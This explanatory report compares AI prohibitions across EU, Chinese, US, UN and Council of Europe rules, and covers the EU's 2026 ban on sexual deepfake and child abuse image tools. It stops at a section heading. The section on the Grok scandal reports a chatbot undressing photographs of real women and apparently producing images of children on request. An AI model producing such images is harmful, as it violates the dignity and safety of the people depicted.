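# Which AI prohibitions countries with different political systems agree on

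## What it means for countries to agree on an AI ban

An AI ban is a legal rule that forbids a use of artificial intelligence, or a product that makes the use possible. The European Union has applied a list of such bans since February 2025. China includes its bans in rules for online services. The United States has bans in federal and state statutes, while presidential orders direct how the government itself uses and buys AI. Many of the same governments have also endorsed statements in United Nations resolutions and in a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Much of the wording is similar, and governments that agree on little else condemn manipulative AI or sexual deepfakes in nearly the same terms.

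Even when countries agree on an AI ban, their laws often forbid different acts and apply to different people. For example, both the EU's AI Act and China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid manipulation. The EU's act (*Chapter II*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe the Chinese target as the manipulation of opinion, and argue that China grades AI risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse. A company that fakes a trending topic may therefore breach the Chinese rule but not the European one, because the fake need not cause anyone significant harm.

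Governments can agree on an AI ban in wording or in practice. They agree in wording when they condemn the same thing in similar terms. Agreement in practice is much harder to reach. It requires governments to forbid the same act to the same kinds of actor, with similar exceptions, and someone to enforce the rule.

### Bans on use and bans on capability

A prohibition forbids an act or a product outright. A restriction allows it on conditions, such as consent, a label, a test or a permit. The AI Act contains both. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it bans employers from using AI to detect their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but only requires deepfakes to carry a label. China also requires labels on synthetic media. Europe and China therefore agree on restricting deepfakes in general, and counting this as a shared ban would overstate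 their agreement.

Exceptions can turn a prohibition into a restriction, so the line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that most AI systems exempted from an EU ban will count as "high-risk". Their makers may sell them but must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

Bans also differ in whether they forbid doing something with an AI system (a use ban) or building or releasing a system that can do it (a capability ban). The difference matters most for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. A law against making a weapon with a model's help leaves the model on the market and works only if the police find the person making the weapon. A capability ban would take effect earlier, but it would also take away the ability's lawful uses.

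Most of the EU's AI prohibitions ban uses. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists them, forbids practices rather than the technology itself. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on sexual deepfake tools, but legislators wrote in the preamble that the ban should not stop companies "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

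That amendment nevertheless restricts more than use. It forbids a company to release a system made to produce the forbidden images. It also forbids the release of an ordinary image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it without significant technical modification. The amendment therefore falls between the two kinds of ban, and it shows that a legislature can regulate the release of a capability without prohibiting companies from building it.

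### Five questions to put to any shared ban

Whether an agreement in wording is also an agreement in practice depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Do the rules forbid the same act?
2. Do they bind companies, the state, or both?
3. Are they legally binding?
4. What do they exempt?
5. Has anyone enforced them?

Whether two countries ban the same act usually depends on small details of wording. The EU forbids AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, but only if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply when police also use verifiable facts about a crime. Another country could condemn "predictive policing" in a speech and mean a much broader or narrower range of uses.

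It is easy to miss whom a ban binds, because bans tend to name acts and leave the actors to a definitions clause. The AI Act's main actors are providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work. Both terms include public authorities. A rule that covers only companies or only government agencies leaves the other group free to do what the rule forbids.

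Comparisons often overlook differences in legal force. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. A long, careful declaration may therefore be a weaker commitment than a less detailed statute. They also warn against judging a country by its best-known document, since other instruments may narrow or widen the gaps in it.

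Exemptions can greatly weaken a ban even when the wording of the prohibition stays the same. The most important exemptions are for the military, the intelligence services and other national security work, because the agencies doing this work are the most likely to want some of the banned systems.

Enforcement is the hardest of the five to judge. A year after the EU's bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. Companies may have complied, or regulators may have barely started work (several countries were still choosing their regulators). Prabhakar and colleagues leave enforcement out of their scoring and grade only what governments have put on paper. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means that a high score in their framework is not evidence that any ban works.

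### Different political systems

The governments compared here make rules in different ways. The EU is a union of 27 democracies. An elected parliament and the member states' ministers pass its laws together, and independent courts can strike those laws down. The United States divides power among a president, Congress, the courts and fifty states, each with its own legislature. China is a one-party state in which the Communist Party leads the legislature, the ministries and the courts. These arrangements affect who can write a ban, who can challenge it, and whether the state is likely to apply it to itself, but they do not by themselves determine whose bans are better drafted or more consistently followed.

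In the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, AI law researcher Xiaotong Sun starts from legal scholar Anu Bradford's well-known description of the American approach to technology as market-driven, the European one as rights-oriented and the Chinese one as state-led. Sun also cites Wenlong Li's objection that such labels miss the conflicts inside each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. The objection has some force for bans, since by Sun's count nearly 40 American states pursued AI legislation in 2025, more than the label "market-driven" would suggest. The labels are more useful for understanding why governments ban a practice. If one government bans it to protect individuals and another to protect public order, they will probably disagree about the exceptions, especially those for the state.

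### The EU AI Act

Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act, contains the fullest list of AI prohibitions in any of the five bodies of rules. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha, in the *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts this binding law with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued. Article 5 originally banned eight practices: harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, crime prediction from profiles, the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, certain emotion recognition, certain biometric categorisation, and live remote biometric identification by police. Those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, to old systems as well as new ones. They cover a small part of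 the field. When preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, and the new bans apply from 2 December. The same amendment postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

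According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers providers anywhere in the world who put AI systems on the EU market, and providers and deployers abroad whose systems' output is used in the EU. It does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that sells one face recognition system to both police and security services must still comply, because the system does not exclusively serve national security. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, the exclusion dates from the last stage of the negotiations and may create legal uncertainty in security work. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes also have no duties as deployers, but open-source developers must still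 comply with Article 5.

Breaking an Article 5 ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. Public bodies may face lighter penalties. Under the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined, and the law firm CMS puts the maximum for the EU's own institutions at €1.5 million. The same ban can therefore apply to a police force and a company while only the company risks a serious fine.

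The Future of Privacy Forum says enforcement began on 2 August 2025, while the Commission gives the date as 2 August 2026. They probably mean different enforcers. National authorities could act on Article 5 from the earlier date, while Cooley lists the later date for the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor. Enforcement is also spread across many bodies. Ireland's draft law would divide the bans among its central bank, workplace relations body, media regulator and data protection authority. The amendment moves some enforcement to the AI Office. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has sole charge of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

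### China's layered rules

China regulates AI through binding administrative rules, which its ministries and agencies issue for one kind of service at a time, rather than through a single statute. Three sets of rules form the core. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require companies to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, require real-name verification of users and labels on the output. The 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments of services that can influence public opinion, and content in line with "core socialist values". Most of these rules are restrictions, but some prohibit particular content and conduct.

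Sun lists two later measures: labelling rules from September 2025, written by four departments, and an ethics review guideline from April 2026, written by ten. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time, though it mostly sets general duties on ethics and risk assessment.

The three core sets of rules apply to companies and other organisations that provide services in mainland China. The generative AI measures exclude those who develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which is similar to Europe's exemption for research. None of the three sets general rules for how the police or security services may use AI. Penalties range from warnings and correction orders to suspension. Fines under the 2022 provisions are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, so the prospect of suspension presumably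 matters more to a large platform.

China's enforcement is more visible than Europe's. The CAC runs recurring "Qinglang" (clean cyberspace) campaigns, which Sun reports have grown to cover AI misuse and deep synthesis. Local regulators have also acted against AI services that failed to file. The market regulator published five AI cases in February 2026, some of them against operators of counterfeit DeepSeek websites. Those were unfair-competition cases, however, and frequent enforcement does not prove that China is enforcing the bans it shares with other countries.

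### US executive orders and the laws beside them

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. WashU Law's *Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* describes such orders as legally binding instruments for directing the federal government. Federal agencies must follow them, and they affect companies mostly through the terms that agencies write into contracts with suppliers. An order cannot create a new crime for the general public, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

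Executive Order 14110 is the standard example of an AI rule that a president can revoke alone. President Biden signed it in 2023, and according to Levy and Perl, it imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. (Sources disagree about how it was revoked. The Trump administration's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the revocation to Order 14179 of 23 January, as do Levy and Perl, while Prabhakar and colleagues put it before that order.) Trump did not need a vote in Congress, whereas repealing one of the EU's bans would require a majority in the Parliament and the agreement of the Council.

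Trump has signed at least ten orders on AI since returning to office. Order 14179 directed agencies to remove barriers to American AI. Another 2025 order promotes AI education (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). Three orders from July 2025 cover exports, ideological bias in government AI tools, and data infrastructure (HSToday, *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*). The government's own list, in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, includes a September 2025 order on childhood cancer and a November 2025 order on the use of AI in science. Order 14365 followed in December. Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers of the most advanced models to give the government up to 30 days to assess them before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The latest order, of 29 September 2026, makes "Super Intelligence"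 the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

None of the ten makes any use of AI illegal for a company or a private person. The July 2025 order on ideological bias comes closest, but it governs only the AI that federal agencies acquire. The June 2026 order is not a restriction, because companies can choose whether to join its review process (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*).

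The executive orders forbid almost nothing, but other US laws do prohibit some uses of AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, but it has legislated on single harms such as sexual deepfakes, and older criminal laws apply whether or not the offender used AI. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that state laws supply many of the binding rules for specific uses. The White House has tried to limit these state laws. Order 14365 directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them. The order does not repeal any state law, and Congress has so far been reluctant to help. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, this time for a law that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Such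 a law might leave state bans on particular uses in place, but it would seriously threaten state limits on models' capabilities.

### UN resolutions and the Council of Europe convention

The UN General Assembly has 193 member states, each with one vote. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss issues and make recommendations, but it cannot bind anyone outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs. Its resolutions on AI therefore carry no penalties, and a government that votes for one and then ignores it has broken no law. A resolution still shows which governments were willing to endorse its wording, and a recorded vote shows which refused. This is evidence only that governments agree on the wording.

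Levy and Perl call the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI the first binding international treaty on AI. Only states that ratify it, European or not, have to carry it out; signing alone creates no such duty. The convention applies to public authorities and to private parties acting for them, and each state has some choice in how it deals with the rest of the private sector. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It sets no fines. Each party has to give it effect through domestic law, so any duties for companies would come from national statutes.

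Side by side, the five bodies of rules compare as follows.

| Body of rules | Who makes it | Legal force | Who must follow it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding law in all member states | Companies and public bodies, including foreign firms that sell into the EU; not military or national security uses | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover; member states decide on fines for public bodies |
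| Chinese AI rules | CAC and other departments | Binding administrative rules | Providers of online services in mainland China | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, fines |
| US executive orders | The president | Binding on the executive branch; revocable at any time | Federal agencies, and contractors through contract terms | None for the general public |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | 193 member states | Not binding | Nobody | None |
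| Council of Europe convention | States that negotiate and ratify it | Binding treaty | Ratifying states; not national defence, and national security is optional | None of its own; national law supplies them |

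## The treaty and the UN texts that name few bans

The international texts on AI that have the most government support prohibit the least. The Council of Europe's convention, the only treaty among them, contains no list of banned uses. The UN General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI call on governments to stop using some systems but do not name them. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, rejected two specific practices in a non-binding recommendation. The convention's history is the best evidence of how this happens, because an early draft included a list of bans.

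### Who negotiated the convention

The Council of Europe opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the organisation's 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states. Five of the eleven were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The organisation had opened the talks to non-European states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe", so the participants came from several regions but were fairly similar politically.

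Neither China nor any African state took part in negotiating the treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody from South or Southeast Asia did either. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

China cannot currently join the convention. Until it enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and the states that helped negotiate it can sign. After that, the Council can invite other countries, but every country that has already joined must consent. The convention is therefore evidence of what European states and some of their partners agree on, but not of agreement between those states and China.

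Accounts differ on how open the talks were. According to the explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports on its page *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that civil society organisations were excluded from the process at the request of the United States. Both accounts could be right if observers attended the committee's main meetings while governments drafted the text in a smaller, closed group.

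### How the list of bans disappeared

Banning particular uses of AI was part of the treaty discussions from the start. In December 2021 a preparatory committee adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which includes a paragraph on "red lines". The committee recommended that the treaty allow for a ban or a moratorium (a temporary ban) on uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk. It wanted negotiators to consider the same for research and development, which would have covered building a system as well as using it. It singled out social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse in unrelated parts of life because of the rating) and biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance. It still allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions".

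The chair of the negotiating committee went further in June 2022 with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which listed practices that "shall be banned" in Article 14. It would have barred public authorities from using AI with biometrics to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. It would also have barred the use of social scoring to determine access to essential services if this led to disproportionate treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. A last clause would have banned any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was unnecessary.

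The biometric ban was much broader than the one the EU later passed, which mainly covers live recognition by the police. Read literally, the earlier ban would have stopped detectives from using AI to match a fingerprint from a crime scene. It may have been too broad to survive, regardless of the politics.

By January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had dropped the list. It required each country only to provide for "the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban", and left the decision to a domestic authority. The chair prepared both drafts, and neither gives a reason for the change or names a government that objected. The evidence does not establish that the United States was responsible, although Statewatch's account suggests it may have been.

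Two explanations in the official papers are more likely. The preparatory committee had recommended a text that countries outside Europe could join, and each named ban adds something that a candidate country might have to change at home. According to the explanatory report, the treaty's approach to risk also assumes that its members are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices" in their own legal and political circumstances, and on that assumption a common list of bans has little purpose.

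The provisions on companies and national security also became weaker, and this happened after the list had gone.

| Text | Bans | Private companies | Defence and national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory paper, December 2021 | Possible, perhaps for research too; two practices singled out | Covered | Defence excluded; national security undecided |
| First draft, June 2022 | Two named practices and a general clause | Covered | Defence excluded |
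| Revised draft, January 2023 | Possible, if a domestic authority thinks them necessary | Covered | Defence excluded |
| Final convention, September 2024 | Each country assesses the need | Each country chooses how to address the risks | Defence excluded; national security optional |

### What the convention requires instead

Under Article 16 of the final text, each country "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that each country decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them or do something milder. It advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks and to set up reviews so that they can lift a ban later.

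If two countries assess police use of emotion recognition, and one bans it while the other buys the technology, both have complied with Article 16. The final wording improves on the January 2023 draft in one way. Under the draft, a government could have a power to ban and never consider using it. Now it must consider the question, but it does not have to do anything more.

The treaty's strongest condemnation is in its preamble, where the signatories oppose the use of AI "for repressive purposes in violation of international human rights law", including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship. A preamble helps courts and governments interpret a treaty but creates no duties. A government that has legalised its surveillance at home will probably deny that the condemnation applies to it.

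The convention also requires members to have measures that protect privacy and prevent discrimination, to give people a way to complain, and to set up independent oversight. They must report to the other members within two years of joining. Members can meet many of these duties with existing laws, so a country with decent data protection and equality laws might change very little. The explanatory report states that the convention creates no new human rights.

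For companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. It must declare which it has chosen. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's treatment of public and private actors reflects the setting in which states negotiated it. In the early declarations, Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, Ukraine chose to take other measures, and the EU chose to rely on its AI Act. Ratification therefore added no bans for companies in the EU beyond those already in Article 5 of the Act.

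The national security exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, whoever carries it out. A contractor that analyses data for an intelligence service can be exempt, while the convention covers a police force investigating burglaries. If an agency uses one system for both kinds of work, the convention still covers the ordinary policing. Exempt activities must comply with international human rights law, as they had to before the convention existed. The text does not define national security, which gives governments considerable discretion over what counts.

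The treaty excludes defence for a different reason. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, so the preparatory committee treated the matter as settled, and the negotiations never covered military AI.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention is a binding treaty, but it does not yet bind anyone. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026. Albania signed most recently, in June.

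To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. The convention enters into force no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified it the day after the October count, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

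Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members from outside the EU, and no EU country has signed separately. Only five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. If dropping the list of bans was meant to attract more countries, it has achieved little so far.

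It is early to judge, though, because treaties often gain members slowly. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention had 66 parties by the end of 2021, many from outside the organisation.

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. It has not ratified, and the database shows no American declaration on companies. Ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Trump administration seems unlikely to ask for one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. A human rights treaty with its own oversight system is hard to reconcile with that position, though Kratsios was not speaking about this convention in particular.

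### What the General Assembly agreed

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the text, and no government asked for a vote. In the passage closest to a prohibition, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems if they are "impossible to operate" without breaking international human rights law, or if they create "undue risks" to human rights.

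The resolution names no such system and assigns nobody to identify one. The impossibility test is very hard to meet because almost any tool has some lawful use. For example, software that picks protesters out of a crowd can also find a missing child. "Undue risks" is an easier test to meet, but each government applies it to its own systems.

The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". The Assembly addresses AI in weapons in separate resolutions, and governments do vote against each other on those.

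China led the next resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries to acquire the skills, computing power and data that AI requires, and it contains no bans. The United States and China had backed each other's texts within four months, a diplomatic success that did not require either country to give up any use of AI.

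The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, so its members could in principle have named a practice to ban and outvoted the governments that use it. The sponsors of both texts sought consensus instead, which attracted many co-sponsors but meant leaving out anything a government would publicly oppose.

### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" in which participants exchange practices and review the panel's findings instead of drafting treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue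 no new money from the regular budget.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Its format allowed at most a summary by the co-chairs, not the adoption of limits on AI, and campaigners focused on the summary's contents.

Five coalitions of civil society groups set out what they wanted in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), dated 31 July. They urged the co-chairs to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" and to give examples:

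- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to worse treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force
- targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The last item would ban a capability, which governments rarely do. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found that their prohibitions address uses nearly four times as often as capabilities.

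The Assembly's March 2024 resolution called on governments to stop using certain systems, but not to pass laws against them, and a government can stop using a system without giving up the right to start again. The coalitions therefore overstate the resolution when they claim that it already calls explicitly for prohibitions or moratoria. The co-chairs' summary would not have committed anyone even if it had included the full list, since a summary records a discussion.

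The coalitions also complained that human rights received uneven attention in Geneva and that they had few chances to engage governments directly. Better procedure might help with these problems, but it would probably not lead to bans. Camelli and de Mooij propose an ambitious roadmap for the Dialogue with six annexes, from a common way of testing advanced models to guidelines for AI in public administration, but none of them lists forbidden uses. The second Dialogue is due in May 2027.

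### UNESCO names two practices

The 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. It is far more direct than any General Assembly text and says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China also accepted this sentence, despite its social credit system and extensive use of surveillance cameras.

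One reason it could do so is that the Recommendation defines neither term, so a government can reject mass surveillance in principle and maintain that its own cameras are ordinary policing. The other reason is that the Recommendation only says what "should" be done. Member states report to UNESCO on how they apply it, but they face no penalty for ignoring it.

The United States was not among the 193 because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. The clearest global rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance was therefore adopted with China's formal support but without a US vote. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026.

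The Recommendation also shows that a text can be specific and still win broad support. Governments will name a practice if doing so creates no legal obligation. The Council of Europe's negotiators had a harder task, because they wanted a binding text that countries well beyond the EU would accept, and they left out the same two practices.

### Whether such texts shape later law

Declarations and recommendations are known as soft law because no court can enforce them. Defenders usually say such texts are not empty, because later statutes and treaties often borrow their language. In AI, later laws have borrowed definitions from them but hardly any bans.

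The drafters took the convention's definition of an AI system from the November 2023 version of a non-binding recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. According to the explanatory report, they did this partly to align countries' terminology. A shared definition is useful because countries can hardly ban the same systems if they disagree about what an AI system is.

Governments left both of UNESCO's practices out of the final, binding text. The draft of June 2022 did ban social scoring, and the explanatory report lists UNESCO's Recommendation among the texts that the negotiators took into account. But the draft's wording closely follows the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which dates from April 2021, seven months before the Recommendation, so UNESCO can hardly have inspired it.

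National rules on general-purpose AI are also mostly soft law. Schwab and colleagues sorted the provisions in their twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

Schwab and colleagues counted provisions as they stood in July 2026, so their figures cannot show whether non-binding rules are becoming binding. They cite practitioners who expect "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared standards that the market enforces. They also cite researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, who think meaningful coordination will have to wait for a cross-border AI crisis.

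Soft law has a more modest use in the meantime because critics can quote it. The coalitions in Geneva relied on a two-year-old resolution that the United States drafted and China co-sponsored, and neither government can easily disown it. That puts some political pressure on both, but it gives a person under surveillance no basis for a lawsuit.

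## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Governments that will not name a forbidden use of AI in a treaty have done so in their own laws on sexual images. The EU, the United States and China all have rules against realistic sexual fakes of real people, and all outlaw sexual images of children. In practice, they nearly agree on images of real children, but for images of adults they punish different people for different reasons.

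### How the Grok scandal led to a European ban

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of women on request to undress them or put them in bikinis, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

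According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), the European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made by Grok. They had to rely on older laws on platforms and personal data because none of the AI Act's eight original bans mentioned sexual images.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not mention them either. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the ban to March 2026, when the Council and the Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions. Ireland, where X has its European headquarters, had already asked for a ban in comments that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated at the start of that month, but warned that careless drafting could have unintended effects. The two institutions reached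 a deal on 7 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026) shows.

The European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The count is a poor measure of support for the ban because the same vote also covered postponing many of the Act's other duties.

Paul Weiss notes only that the ban coincided with the investigations. The evidence that Grok led to the ban is circumstantial but strong. The November proposal did not include the ban, but by March both legislators wanted it. The final text also covers general-purpose systems that lack safeguards, a description that fits Grok much better than a specialist undressing app.

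### What the EU bans cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans sexual deepfake tools. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made or altered without that person's consent.

For adults, each part of the definition narrows the ban. "Realistic" describes how the person looks or sounds, whatever the setting, so the ban covers a believable nude of a politician on the Moon but not a cartoon. It does not cover pictures of adults who do not exist, because no real person is identifiable. "Intimate parts" means mainly the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so Article 5 does not prohibit software that puts a clothed colleague in an ordinary bikini. Many of the Grok requests were for bikini images, so the ban misses much of what caused the scandal, although data protection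 law may still apply.

Consent must be explicit and cover the particular image. A model who posed nude for a photographer has not agreed to an AI-generated video. Altering an image does not count as manipulation if the new version leaves the person no more exposed and the sexual activity unchanged. Using AI only to brighten a stolen nude photograph therefore does not break this law, though it may break others. The law also allows doctors to use AI to produce intimate images of patients who cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

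The ban on child abuse material applies regardless of consent and also covers wholly synthetic images that depict no real child. The exceptions are for activities that national law already permits, such as police investigations and tests of whether a model will produce the material.

### When the maker of an AI system is liable

Both bans apply to ordinary image generators that lack adequate safeguards, but only if the forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". A one-off result would not meet this test, nor would a result that users can get only by retraining the model.

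The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards but don't require any particular one. A provider can remove sexual material from its training data, train the model to refuse requests, filter prompts and outputs, detect abusive users and let victims report images. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also respond when people find a way around them.

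The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot for regulators to decide. The standard should become stricter as filters improve, but a company cannot easily tell in advance how many failures will be allowed. This is even harder for open models. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can watch for abuse and fix the system, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The law requires corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. If someone else turns the open model into an undressing app, that person becomes the app's provider and breaks the ban directly.

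Deployers break the bans only if they use a system in order to make the material. Private users are not deployers, so the bans do not cover a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph. National criminal law has to cover that case. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing such fakes when doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

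### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December 2026, when the bans took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their app stores, search results and social networks, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the new bans. It also published draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

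A German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, checked the ten leading nudification sites that afternoon for Green members of the European Parliament and could still reach nine, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million from the EU. The tenth, which had apparently gone offline, was subject to Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, but the operators had had more than four months' notice.

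*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why enforcement will be hard. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. The 50 include members whose names appeared only in leftover search listings. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait or biography. These pages are not themselves AI systems, and the researchers want the EU to extend its rules to cover them.

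They also found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. The AI Office supervises systems like Grok, but national authorities must pursue most of the small operators, who may have no European office or assets to seize. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, was already urging governments to enforce the ban in October.

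### The United States punishes publication

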